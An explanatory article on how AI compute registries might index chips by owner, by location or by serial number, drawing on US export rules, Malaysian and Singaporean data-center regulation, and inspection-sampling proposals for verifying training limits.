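# Indexing AI compute registries by owner, by location, or by both

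## What a compute registry records and what its index decides

A compute registry is an official list of the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence systems, or of the installations companies build from them. Mandatory reports keep it current. A typical entry would give the number and type of chips, the company responsible for them (the holder) and their location. *AI Model Registries* (2024), a study of what governments might ask AI developers to disclose, adds whether a developer keeps its hardware on site or rents it from a cloud provider. The registry's designers have to decide early whether to index entries by holder, by location or by both.

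### Accelerators, clusters, sites and TPP

These chips are accelerators, processors specialized for the large, repetitive calculations that AI models need. Other accelerators are usually compared to Nvidia's H100, released in 2022. Its 2024 successor, the H200, is essentially the same chip with more memory, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. A server commonly holds eight accelerators, and data centers keep the servers in racks.

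A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one job, such as training a large model. A site is the building or campus that houses them. The two usually coincide because long connections slow the chips down, but a cluster can span several sites, and one building may hold several clusters that belong to different companies. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) treats any computing power that works as a single system as one cluster, even if its parts are far apart. American export law now takes a similar approach. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Holland & Knight, separate sites count together as "linked data centers" when a network lets them operate as one pooled resource.

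Because accelerators differ in speed, a bare count of chips is a poor measure of what someone could do with them. US export rules use total processing performance, or TPP. The Compute Law Blog, a guide for compliance officers, gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can perform each second, and the bit length is the size of the numbers it works on. The factor of two counts both operations in each step. Manufacturers' advertised speeds already include this factor, so an H200, which Tom's Hardware lists at 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, scores 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. The H100 has the same score. AMD's MI325X scores 20,800, so about 760 of them equal 1,000 H100s.

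The 2023 US rules controlled a chip if its total processing performance (TPP) was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 if its performance relative to its area was also high, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). An H100's TPP is almost ten times the lower figure. But TPP measures only arithmetic. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, although IFP points out that the H200's extra memory makes it better at running finished models.

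### Why governments want to count chips

Data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy, but accelerators are physical objects made by a handful of producers, and a large installation needs thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. Sastry and colleagues therefore argue that computing power is easier to detect, withhold and measure than AI's other inputs. They list an international chip registry among the tools that would help governments see what is happening in the field, but would exclude small-scale computing from it. The information a government wants depends on its purpose, and four purposes have driven the proposals so far.

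Export control is the most pressing of them. The United States restricts sales of advanced accelerators to companies that are headquartered in China, Macau and a number of other countries, or whose ultimate parent (the firm at the top of the chain of ownership) is headquartered there. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that licenses chip exports (hereafter Commerce's export bureau), has extended the restriction to chips that such companies use over a network. Its newest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Chips now need a license if they are bound for any data center that gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 758 H100s. To apply the rule, an official needs to know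 a data center's capacity, who uses it and each user's ultimate parent.

Overseeing large training runs requires a different figure, the size of each cluster. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that regulators rely on developers to report this total. Regulators can check a reported total against the most computation the cluster could have done in the time available. At full theoretical speed, 1,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers would need 117 days to pass the European threshold, and 10,000 would need about 12. Real runs are slower, so a developer that reports a long run on a small cluster may be telling the truth, but a report of a small run on a very large cluster would give regulators reason to ask questions.

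Verifying international agreements would require the most complete record. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a worldwide registry as part of a system for halting training above an agreed limit. Under such an agreement, a chip in a warehouse matters as much as one in use, because its holder could install it later. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest registering even data centers that hold no AI chips but could be converted.

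Energy planners, by contrast, need to know the megawatts at each site and have little need to know who owns the chips. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, of which 55 are running, and its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complains that operators reserve grid capacity one to three years before they can use it. Malaysiakini's *政府将立法监管数据中心，研究取缔管制晶片再出口* (2026), a report in Chinese on the country's planned data center law, gives his example of an operator that reserves 100 megawatts but draws only 50, and would have to pay for the unused 50 too.

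### Fields and indexes

Filing order matters less in a database than in a paper archive, where it determined what a clerk could find. An official can search a database by any field and sort the same entries by company or by town.

Here, a registry's index is the attribute to which the law ties the duty to report. It determines who must report, which events require an update, what unit the registry uses for its totals and, in most designs, which authority keeps the entry. A field is only information recorded when a report fell due, and searching by it doesn't change any of these rules.

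Scher and Thiergart propose a chip registry that would record each chip's owner and location. They name a sale as the event that requires an update, after which the registry must show the new owner and location. Unless the law also requires moves to be reported, this registry is indexed by owner, with location as a field.

### One chip, sold and then moved

Suppose Firm A, of Singapore, owns an H100 in a data center in Johor, in southern Malaysia. In March Firm A sells the chip to Firm B, of California, and it keeps running in the same data center. In September Firm B ships the chip to a data center near São Paulo but still owns it. Suppose also that every country involved runs its own registry and that all of them use the same index.

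| | Index by owner | Index by location |
|---|---|---|
| March: who reports the sale | Firm A and Firm B | Nobody |
| March: totals | Firm A loses 15,832 TPP and Firm B gains it | The Johor site's total stays the same |
| March: authority | The entry passes from Singapore to the United States | Malaysia keeps the entry |
| September: who reports the move | Nobody | The operators of the two sites |
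| September: totals | Firm B's total stays the same | Johor loses 15,832 TPP and São Paulo gains it |
| September: authority | The United States keeps the entry | The entry passes from Malaysia to Brazil |

Each index misses one of the two events, and adding fields does little to help. If the owner index has a field for location, Firm B will have entered Johor in March, and the field will still say Johor in December, after the chip has moved. Firm B has broken no law, because its duty to report arises only from a sale and it has sold nothing. If the location index has a field for the owner, the Johor entry will list Firm A until the chip leaves the building. A legislature can fix either gap by also requiring a report of the missed event, and the registry then has two indexes and two sets of people who must report.

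The Malaysian minister told reporters that companies had rented space in local data centers, imported accelerators and then shipped them out again. A registry updated only when chips were sold could have kept listing those chips in Malaysia.

Whether a registry counts by site or by company matters most when it has a minimum size. Scher and Thiergart would have a data center register once it draws more than one megawatt, which they equate with roughly 1,000 H100s. A company with 900 H100s at each of twenty sites would then own 18,000 without having to register any. If the same threshold applied to companies, it would have to register them all. If ten tenants each had 300 H100s in one building, the site would hold 3,000 and have to register, but under a company threshold no tenant would. The American provision on linked data centers covers the twenty-site case only if a network joins the sites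 into one resource.

Authority is less automatic than the table makes it look. A country usually has authority over owners established there and buildings located there, but it can also order its exporters to report on chips abroad, as the United States now does.

### Units of entry, and the serial number as a third key

A registry can have one entry per chip, server, cluster, site or company. This choice is separate from the choice of index, though some combinations are awkward. For example, a registry with one entry per company can hardly be used to track a chip from Johor to São Paulo.

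Entries for single chips are the most flexible, because officials can add them up into any larger unit, whereas nobody can break a site's total down by owner. They are also by far the most numerous. There are millions of accelerators, while Scher and Thiergart estimate that there are at most tens of thousands of data centers above one megawatt. Servers are what people actually buy and ship, but a technician may replace a chip inside one. Clusters correspond best to training runs, but an operator can join two clusters or divide one by changing the network, without a sale or delivery that would reveal the change.

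A site has an address that an inspector can visit and an electricity meter, but the meter reading is not a reliable count of the chips inside. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains why. Nvidia rates the H100 at 700 watts and the newer B200 at 1,000, but neither chip necessarily draws its rated power in use. Processors, memory, networking equipment and cooling also consume an unknown share of the total, and months may pass between a chip's import and its installation. Ansari considers power readings usable for coarse detection but says they cannot, on their own, distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling. Indexing by company keeps the list of entries short, provided the rules settle whether a subsidiary counts separately or together with its ultimate parent.

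Besides owner and location, a registry can be indexed by each chip's serial number. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose opening a file for each chip at manufacture and logging its later owners and transfers there. Sastry and colleagues likewise propose combining reports of every transfer with a unique identifier on each chip. Owner and location then become entries in the chip's file. Officials can detect when two companies declare the same chip, and they can reconcile an exporter's list with a data center's list item by item. But a serial number doesn't determine who must report a change, or whether a sale or a move triggers the report. The file for the H100 in Johor could have the correct serial number and still list the wrong country.

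### How things stand in December 2026

Governments have so far imposed only partial duties, with no common index. The November rule requires a license for advanced accelerators going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. It exempts chips for companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States, provided that monthly reports are filed. According to the National Law Review's summary, the reports must name the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination and any further end users, and must give the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date. The reports therefore cover both owner and place, but the duty to report arises only from an export, a re-export or a transfer within a country. Moving chips between two buildings that the same company owns in Malaysia would ordinarily not trigger it. The summary also does not mention serial numbers. If an exporter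 reports 5,000 chips and two Malaysian operators later declare 2,500 each, the totals match, but nobody can tell from them whether these are the same chips. Commerce's export bureau has posted filing instructions and warned that they may change.

The US government had earlier planned to count domestic clusters. Sheppard Mullin's *Commerce Takes On AI* (2024) describes a 2024 proposal that would have required US companies to report every quarter on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s working on 16-bit numbers. That threshold is more than 130 times the one at which the November rule applies abroad. The proposal was based on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

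Malaysia's minister wants a planned law to require the operator, location and number of accelerators for each data center, according to the news report *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). This would in effect be an index by location. The reporting duty would cover only chips subject to US export controls, and the bill should reach Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The minister has not said whether operators would have to give serial numbers or admit inspectors.

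Two other efforts, the Chip Security Act (a bill before the US Congress) and a tracking scheme that Nvidia runs for its own chips, focus on location. The EU AI Act's threshold applies to the compute used to train a model, not to the stock of chips, and Britain relies on voluntary cooperation. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and Britain in April 2026 and found that none had an independent technical means of checking reported training compute. His comparison leaves out China, where the state's national computing-network platforms may hold their own inventories.

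## The case for indexing by owner

Several compute registry designs published since 2023 would list each chip under the company that owns it. The reasons for doing so are more legal and commercial than technical.

### Duties, documents and totals

Whichever index a registry uses, a person or company has to file the reports and pay the penalty if they are false. An owner index puts that party's name at the head of the entry. Lenders' registries also list claims on movable equipment under the borrower's name. Export law applies to companies too, and the US rule of November 2026 continues to bind them after delivery, even if the chips do not move. According to National Law Review, if a foreign data center later begins to give a company from a restricted country more computing power than the rule allows, whoever makes the transfer, such as its owner or operator, needs authorization from Commerce's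 export bureau.

Outsiders can estimate who owns AI chips because both the seller and the buyer record each sale in their accounts. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, announced a dataset built from such records. Epoch AI uses chip vendors' reported revenue to estimate how many chips were sold, then divides these among buyers using earnings statements and analysts' estimates. The dataset even covers TPUs, the accelerators that Google designs for itself, because a vendor, Broadcom, reports revenue from them. Epoch AI finds that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle control about two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*.

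These totals did not require mandatory reporting, but they are less informative about smaller buyers. Nvidia's five biggest customers accounted for only slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter to January 2026. Its other customers were driving its growth, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown of them. Vendors also book a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a server assembler rather than the final buyer. A law requiring every seller to report would fill much of this gap, because the assembler would have to report its own sale and the records would continue to the final buyer.

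The government could start such a registry with the cooperation of very few firms. Ansari rates a chip registry as feasible in the near term and notes that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips this advanced in 2023. Before the 2024 election, the research group Convergence Analysis assessed a possible US registry and concluded that the government would need to work with only two or three American vendors to register chips at manufacture, because Nvidia and AMD then had more than 95% of the market. The list of vendors may since have grown a little, as Broadcom was planning in April 2026 to sell TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, according to Epoch AI.

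Totals by company matter because a company can combine its chips. In the earlier example of a firm with 900 H100s at each of twenty sites, one site running at full theoretical speed would need 130 days to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. All 18,000 chips together would need six and a half days. Even if the firm has never linked its sites, it could do so, or move the chips into one hall, without buying anything or asking another owner.

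A company's total is only an upper limit on the computing power it could put into one training run. Google's total, as Epoch AI points out, covers its AI laboratory, its advertising and search systems, and the chips it rents to others. Totals can also understate how much computing power a company uses. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so their entries would be small. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents a separate dataset of chip users for that reason.

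### What four designs would record

Shavit (2023) makes the most detailed argument for an owner directory in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, a proposal for verifying rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla was a language model.) Sastry and colleagues describe an international registry of chip transfers. An essay for general readers in the magazine *Asterisk* describes a simpler registry. The fourth design is for a body called the Organisation Housing the GPU & Others' Owners Database, or OHGOOD. (GPUs are the type of accelerator that Nvidia makes.)

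| Design | What it records | Events that require an update | Keeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Each chip's unique ID and owner | Resale, damage | An international consortium of governments |
| Sastry and colleagues | Transfers of new, cutting-edge chips | Any transfer by a maker, seller or reseller | None named |
| Asterisk | Each chip's number and owner | Sale, damage, retirement | Most plausibly a government agency |
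| OHGOOD | Each chip's ID, technical details, owner and any renter | Sale, rental, loss, destruction | An international non-profit |

None of the four lists moving chips without changing their owner as an event that requires an update. OHGOOD's designers say the organization might later start tracking chips to a particular data center.

Shavit proposes a chip directory that starts at the factory and is run by a consortium, because no single government can watch the whole supply chain. Monitors would count the silicon wafers from which chips are made, perhaps by filming the key machines, and other countries would look for new factories by tracking sales of lithography equipment. Other firms then cut up the wafers and package the chips. Because this stage is less concentrated, Shavit wants secure, verifiable transport at each step, with the most recent holder responsible for anything that goes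 missing. Once a chip reached its final owner, the directory would list its ID under that owner's name, and the owner would have to report a resale. If a company claimed to have lost a large number of chips, the consortium could investigate whether it was lying.

Sastry and colleagues describe a ledger of transfers, which is nearly the same thing. An official can calculate a company's current holding by subtracting the chips it has passed on from those it has received. Auditors could use the ledger to detect diverted chips and decide who is liable. The paper offers this as an illustration, and its many authors disagree about which of its proposals would be desirable. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further and makes a registry of this kind the first phase of a larger scheme, with random audits among the later steps. It describes chip producers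 and sellers as "fully capable of tracking and reporting these transfers".

If a ledger relied on sellers' reports, a seller could claim to have passed on 1,000 chips and keep them. To prevent this, the OHGOOD proposal would require the buyer, and preferably the seller too, to confirm every transfer, and it suggests a deadline of seven days. If chips carried a suitable cryptographic key, a buyer could prove possession by installing a chip and having it produce a signature. A seller has no equivalent way to prove that it no longer has a chip. Resellers could hardly unpack and install every chip they handle, so their entries in the register would depend on matching statements from the buyer and seller. Buyers would also have to declare their ultimate owners, to stop them from hiding behind shell companies.

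Such a registry does not need to track most people who buy only a few chips. Shavit would exempt individuals as long as they account for a small fraction of purchases. OHGOOD would stop tracking a chip once a low-risk owner had it, but would keep a reference such as the retailer's order number. If a high-risk company later bought the chip, the company would have to register it again.

The OHGOOD proposal also gives buyers a financial reason to register. The chip's developer would pay a refundable deposit of, say, 5% of the price, which the register would return over five years to whoever owned the chip at the time of each payment. On a $40,000 chip, the deposit would be $2,000, repaid at $400 a year. A buyer who failed to register would lose the payments, and officials could tell from the unclaimed money that they no longer knew who owned the chip.

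The registry proposed in Asterisk's essay is the simplest. Manufacturers already put unique numbers on advanced chips, and these are fairly hard to remove, so the registry's keeper would mainly have to match numbers with owners. The essay cites registries of cars, shares and nuclear material as precedents. It concedes that an owner could spread a large holding over many small projects, so it also proposes that anyone with a large number of chips register each training run in advance, probably with the same keeper. Convergence Analysis considered an American version in which the Commerce Department's export bureau would keep the registry, and warned that the bureau was severely underfunded.

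### Random inspections need a complete list

In Shavit's system, inspectors would also use the directory to choose which chips to examine. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the AI model in its memory. The developer would keep a record of how it trained the model, and inspectors would check the fingerprints against that record. A fingerprint from a single chip would be enough to expose a forbidden training run, so inspectors could examine a random sample of chips.

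If a share q of a company's listed chips took part in a violation, and inspectors examine n chips chosen at random, the chance that they find at least one is:

P = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With q at 1% and n at 300, the chance of detecting the violation is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%, assuming that an inspection always reveals a chip's part in the violation. If the share stays the same, 300 inspections work about as well on a list of a million chips as on a list of 10,000. But a run on 1,000 chips uses 1% of a stock of 100,000 and only 0.1% of a stock of a million. With the larger stock, inspectors would need to examine about 3,000 chips for the same chance of detection. They therefore need the company's total to decide how many chips to inspect.

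The list also needs to be complete. Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips, uses 1,000 of them in a violation and leaves some of those 1,000 off the list. Inspectors again examine 300 listed chips.

| Offending chips left off the list | Offending share of the list | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 78% |
| 900 | 0.1% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case more inspections would not help. Inspectors could examine all 99,000 listed chips and find nothing wrong.

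Shavit's own formula allows for the fact that a chip may not have saved a fingerprint in time. To detect a run with probability p, inspectors must examine s chips in every inspection period, where:

s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − (H/aTC)(1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × (Tm/T)

H is the number of operations that the rule allows, a is the number one chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days, so H/aT is the smallest number of chips that could do the work. Dividing by C, the company's total number of chips, gives the share q from the simpler formula. The next factor is the chance that a chip saving an average of f fingerprints a day saves at least one during an inspection period of Tm days. If a chip saves one every ten days on average and the period is 30 days, that chance is about 95%. The final factor, Tm/T, accounts for the several chances inspectors get during a long run. The guarantee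 covers only runs of at least 2H operations, because fingerprints from the first H operations don't show that the run broke the rule.

For a company with 100,000 H100s, Shavit calculates that inspectors would need to examine about 770 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a run of roughly 10^25 operations. Catching a run more than ten times as large would take only 60. For a run the size of the one that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, they would need to examine over 24,000, nearly a quarter of the company's stock, so the method suits only large runs. If there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, he estimates that inspectors would examine about 232,000 a year to catch runs of 10^25 operations. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021. The number of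 inspections rises in proportion to both the number of chips and their speed, so his 2023 estimate needs regular revision.

Owners who are inspected individually could evade detection by each lending a few chips to a shared training run. Shavit proposes sampling from all owners at once, as if they were a single company, but this takes many more inspections. Chips that companies bought before any registry existed are a harder problem. Shavit wrote in 2023 that vendors had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, some of which governments might be unable to find. Anyone who collected enough of these could train a model on chips that no inspector would ever select. Older chips become less important as they age, but each year without a registry adds newer ones.

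### When the chips leave and the title stays

If Firm B had shipped its H100 from Johor to China instead of to São Paulo, an owner index would still list the right owner and the right total, but an export-control official would learn nothing about the diversion from either. Asterisk treats whether chips stay in countries that enforce the rules as a separate question from its registry, and relies on export controls to keep them there. Epoch AI's ownership figures have a similar limit, since Epoch AI does not say which countries the chips are in. It also keeps its estimate of Nvidia chips smuggled into China separate from its estimate of official sales.

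Supporters of an owner index can reply that the law could make owners report moves as well as sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require governments to give at least 14 days' notice of any planned transfer of AI chips, within a country or across a border, except in emergencies. To comply, a government would have to get the information from the chips' holders. In the example, Firm B would announce its shipment in August, and officials would change the location in its entry in September. The duty to report moves is a feature of a location index, but the registry would otherwise still be indexed by owner.

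Companies with chips abroad already have similar duties. The November rule requires the US-headquartered companies that receive the chips to file monthly reports, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026), a guide by the law firm Katten. Washington could require those reports to include moves between a company's own buildings. Foreign owners would be harder to cover. Convergence Analysis found no American precedent for requiring two foreign companies to report a transfer between themselves. It thought the government could force them to by threatening to cut them off from American suppliers, but expected allies to object.

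The reply works well for honest companies. A dishonest company is harder to catch moving chips than selling them, because OHGOOD can ask the buyer to confirm a sale, but there is no buyer when a company ships chips to itself. For shipments that cross a border, Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that customs officers check them against the registry and seize undeclared chips, though smugglers will try to avoid customs.

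Inspections offer another check, because an owner must be able to produce any chip on its list. Suppose Firm B lists 10,000 chips in Johor but has secretly sent 100 of them abroad. If inspectors ask to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, they have about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the missing chips. The inspectors have to visit Johor at short notice. Shavit would also let owners bring the selected chips to a neutral inspection site. This protects their trade secrets but shows only that they still have the chips, since Firm B could pass by flying a chip back from abroad.

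Even a successful inspection finds a violation only after it has happened. Officials can then punish the owner, and a large cloud company has a great deal to lose, including its supply of new chips. A firm that smugglers set up for a single shipment has much less to lose. It would forfeit any deposit not yet refunded, at most $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, which a buyer in a restricted country might gladly cover. If the chips never cross a border, there is no customs check either, and officials must rely on the owner's report of where they are until the next inspection.

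## The case for indexing by location

If only owners report where chips are, officials have no independent report to check when an owner moves its own chips. A registry indexed by location provides one, because each data center's operator has to declare the chips that arrive and leave, whoever owns them. When Firm B moves an H100 from rented space in Johor to São Paulo, officials can compare the reports from the two sites' operators. If Firm B operates both sites itself, officials lose that independent check, but inspectors can still visit both buildings.

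### Counting what is in the building

Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a low-tech way to check where chips are. International inspectors would visit data centers, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none leave. Governments could start immediately because the method needs no new hardware, but they would have to let foreign inspectors in. The inspectors would work from a list of buildings, much as nuclear inspectors keep accounts facility by facility.

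Site inspections can also expose some chips that an owner has left off its list, which sampling from the list cannot do. In the earlier example, a company owns 100,000 chips and declares 99,000. If the other 1,000 are in a declared hall, inspectors who count everything there will find 1,000 more than declared, without needing to know any serial numbers or who owns what. At eight chips to a server, they would have 12,500 servers to count and could open a few to check the contents. The method fails if the company keeps the 1,000 chips in an undeclared building.

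Buildings also change more slowly than the companies inside them. On 24 November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed International, a Singapore cloud company, and six related entities in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, alleging a risk that they would divert chips. Megaspeed denies the allegations. In response, Malaysia's trade ministry had the country's investment agency tell data center operators not to host, lease space to or serve any of the seven, according to The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026). A corporate group can set up an eighth company in days, and officials may take months to connect it to the other seven, but the group cannot replace a data center that fast. With a registry indexed by location, officials would know which operators to ask, though the operators would still have to recognize the new tenant.

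### Permits, grid connections and fines

Governments have more power over a large data center than over most chip owners, because the data center cannot open without their permission. In Malaysia, a task force checks each application against the available power and water before approving it, according to *Government To Approve Data Centre Projects*, a July 2026 report from the state news agency Bernama. The investment agency will then use reports every six months to monitor compliance at approved projects, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia* (2026). The reports that operators already have to file could include a chip count.

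Singapore went further in October 2026, when its parliament passed a law that licenses data centers by their electrical load. CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability* gives the details. An operator needs a license if its computing equipment draws at least 3 megawatts, and must then meet energy-efficiency requirements. At 10 megawatts or more, cloud data centers and those that rent out space need a second license, which covers security and resilience. The maximum fine for most breaches is S$1 million or 10% of the licensee's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. About two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers will need the resilience license, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*.

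Singapore wrote this law to save energy and prevent outages, and its thresholds are too high for export control. At Scher and Thiergart's rough rate of 1,000 H100s per megawatt, a site just below 3 megawatts could hold nearly 3,000 H100s, almost four times the 758 at which the US rule on remote access begins to apply. But the law will give the regulator a list of large sites, with a named company responsible for each. The operator of a 10-megawatt data center has a building, a grid connection and a license to lose, unlike a firm set up for a single shipment.

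### Malaysia's planned law

Malaysia is the country closest to combining such powers with a count of chips. Its trade minister described the plan in a speech on 12 November 2026, but news agencies differed on what he had committed to. Reuters, in *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, reported that the government was only considering a law and that it expected disclosures from applicants for new data centers. Bernama's firmer and broader account, as relayed by The Vanguard USA (2026), was that the law will require data centers to disclose their electricity use and chip imports, and that the government also needs to know which large cloud companies are behind each site.

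The difference between the accounts matters because 55 of the 117 approved projects are already running. If the duty fell only on new applicants, the registry would start without any of the data centers that now hold chips. The minister's other remarks suggest a wider duty. According to Malaysiakini, he said data centers would remain under supervision after receiving their permits.

He gave two reasons for wanting the information. One was to plan the electricity supply, since the 117 projects have a combined maximum demand of about 23,500 megawatts, or 200 megawatts each on average. The other was to make sure that chips under US restrictions stay in Malaysia for domestic use. If American officials wanted to confirm where such chips had gone, he said, they could ask his government, which could name the data center using them. An index by location is well suited to that request, because with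 an index by owner Malaysia could name only the company that bought the chips and would then have to ask the company where they were.

Much remains undecided besides serial numbers and inspections. The Digital Ministry is still drafting the bill, and the government has yet to approve it for Parliament. The ministry is also studying whether existing law allows action against companies that re-export restricted chips. If the law provides for inspections, they would be harder because it would cover only chips under US export controls. An inspector who counted 5,000 accelerators in a hall would have to identify the controlled ones before comparing their number with the operator's declaration.

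A government can know very little about the contents of buildings it has approved, as the weeks after the speech showed. On 18 November the minister said Malaysia would notify all 117 projects of the new American requirements once it had clarified them. He had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips in breach of US rules, and he wanted to see shipping manifests before acting. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*. On 1 December he told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked Washington for a list of importers so that his government and its customs officers could create registry records and watch for onward shipments, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

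Supporters of a location index can reply that Malaysia lacked the information because it had never asked for it. An analyst quoted by The Straits Times said that operators had not previously had to disclose their customers, and that most have confidentiality agreements with them. A law requiring disclosure would probably override those agreements. But the analyst added that colocation operators, which rent out space and power to customers who bring their own machines, may have little idea who ultimately uses the computing power. Such an operator could report that a tenant had brought in 500 servers, but might not know who was using them.

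### Finding sites from outside

Large data centers are conspicuous, so a government can check a list of them without relying on operators. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, argues that a data center big enough to train a leading model draws too much power and covers too much ground to hide. Rahman cites work by Epoch AI for the claim that regulators can track such sites with satellite imagery and by monitoring the power grid. An operator that left a 200-megawatt site off the register could expect officials, or even private researchers, to notice.

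Scher and Thiergart expect that secret data centers may be difficult to detect, and Rahman thinks that heat and electricity readings would be useless for finding installations small enough to escape registration. Even for a large site, a picture of the roof shows that a data center exists but not which chips are inside, or whether any are accelerators. Many of Malaysia's data centers, for example, run social media and online shopping.

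A site's electricity meter narrows the range of possible accelerator counts but doesn't give an exact number. A site drawing 20 megawatts could have about 21,400 H100s, if three-quarters of the power goes to them and they run at their rated 700 watts. It could instead have 10,000 B200s, if only half the power goes to them and they run at 1,000 watts.

The meter is also not much help in detecting theft or diversion. If someone removed 300 H100s from the 20-megawatt site, the load would fall by at most 210 kilowatts plus the power for their servers and cooling. That is little more than 1%, and a change in the weather or lower use over a weekend could hide it.

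Reserved capacity is an even weaker guide. Malaysia's data centers were drawing 603 megawatts in June 2025, less than half of their maximum demand of 1,276 megawatts, according to figures from the country's Energy Commission that Bernama reported. An official who used maximum demand to estimate the number of chips would have gotten about twice as many as the electricity in use could support.

Power data is more useful for catching large discrepancies. If an operator imports 20,000 H100s and its site still draws only 2 megawatts a year later, most of the chips cannot be running there, because at full load the chips alone would need 14 megawatts. They may still be in their boxes or have left the country. Officials would then have a reason to visit the site. Tom's Hardware concludes that reliable verification would need physical audits or some way to track individual processors.

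### Gathering chips into declared facilities

A list of sites would be far more useful if the law said where chips were allowed to be. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2025 draft treaty by Scher and co-authors, would do this by having governments gather AI chips into declared facilities and monitor them there. According to Rahman, the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and allow runs between 10^22 and 10^24 under monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be registered.

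Under such a rule, keeping a large group of chips outside a declared facility would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not need to show what the chips had been doing. They also would not need to follow every sale. If a company sold its chips to another company and the chips stayed in the same declared hall, the same cameras would still cover them. The list of sites would then be nearly sufficient on its own.

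A location index would not be enough at the start. To know whether all the chips had arrived, officials would need to know how many existed and who had bought them, information that comes from manufacturers and sellers. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart argue that inspections in general work only if governments also secure the supply chain against smuggling, because otherwise new chips could go straight to places that inspectors never visit.

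Consolidation would also be a much greater intervention than a duty to report. Owners would have to move working equipment or hand it over to someone else's facility, and governments would have to accept foreign monitors in their most valuable data centers. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that this access may be politically difficult to obtain, but they include centralizing and tracking existing chips among the measures that need an early start. They also note that concentrating chips in fewer countries, for instance through export controls, reduces the number of governments that have to take part. No government has yet adopted anything like mandatory consolidation. Under Malaysia's plan, officials would know where chips are, but companies could still choose which building to put them in.

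### The objection from many small sites

The main argument against relying on a list of sites is that a developer could spread its chips over many places, each too small to require registration. In an appendix titled "Track AI Chips, Not Data Centers", Scher and Thiergart say they would rather follow chips through the supply chain than count on discovering secret data centers. They expect advances in distributed training to let many data centers act as one, and they think hidden sites may be hard to find. They also argue that chips are closer than buildings to the activity governments want to regulate, and that the supply chain is narrow enough to monitor.

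Scher and Thiergart argue against searching for undeclared buildings, which is a weaker objection to a location index than the appendix's title suggests. They still want inspectors in declared buildings, and they say that in practice governments should monitor both chips and data centers. Their argument does mean that a registry should not rely on buildings alone to reveal undeclared chips.

The severity of the problem depends on how well training works across scattered sites. Accelerators in one cluster exchange data constantly, over connections thousands of times faster than a home internet line. In newer methods, separate groups of chips each train their own copy of a model for a while and then combine the results, so they communicate much less. Rahman built a simulator to estimate the cost of training this way. It assumes that no site has more computing power than 16 H100s, the limit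 in the draft treaty, that the sites communicate over consumer internet connections, and that the developer has up to two years.

In the smallest run Rahman models, just above 10^24 operations, scattered chips do about 80% as much useful work as they would in a single cluster. In the worst case they do about 15%. Most of the loss in the larger runs comes from combining many copies of the model that have each learned from different data. Slow connections make a run equivalent to 10^25 operations (the EU's threshold) in a single cluster about three times as expensive. Rahman doesn't consider that a substantial barrier, and it probably isn't one for a well-funded developer determined to avoid oversight.

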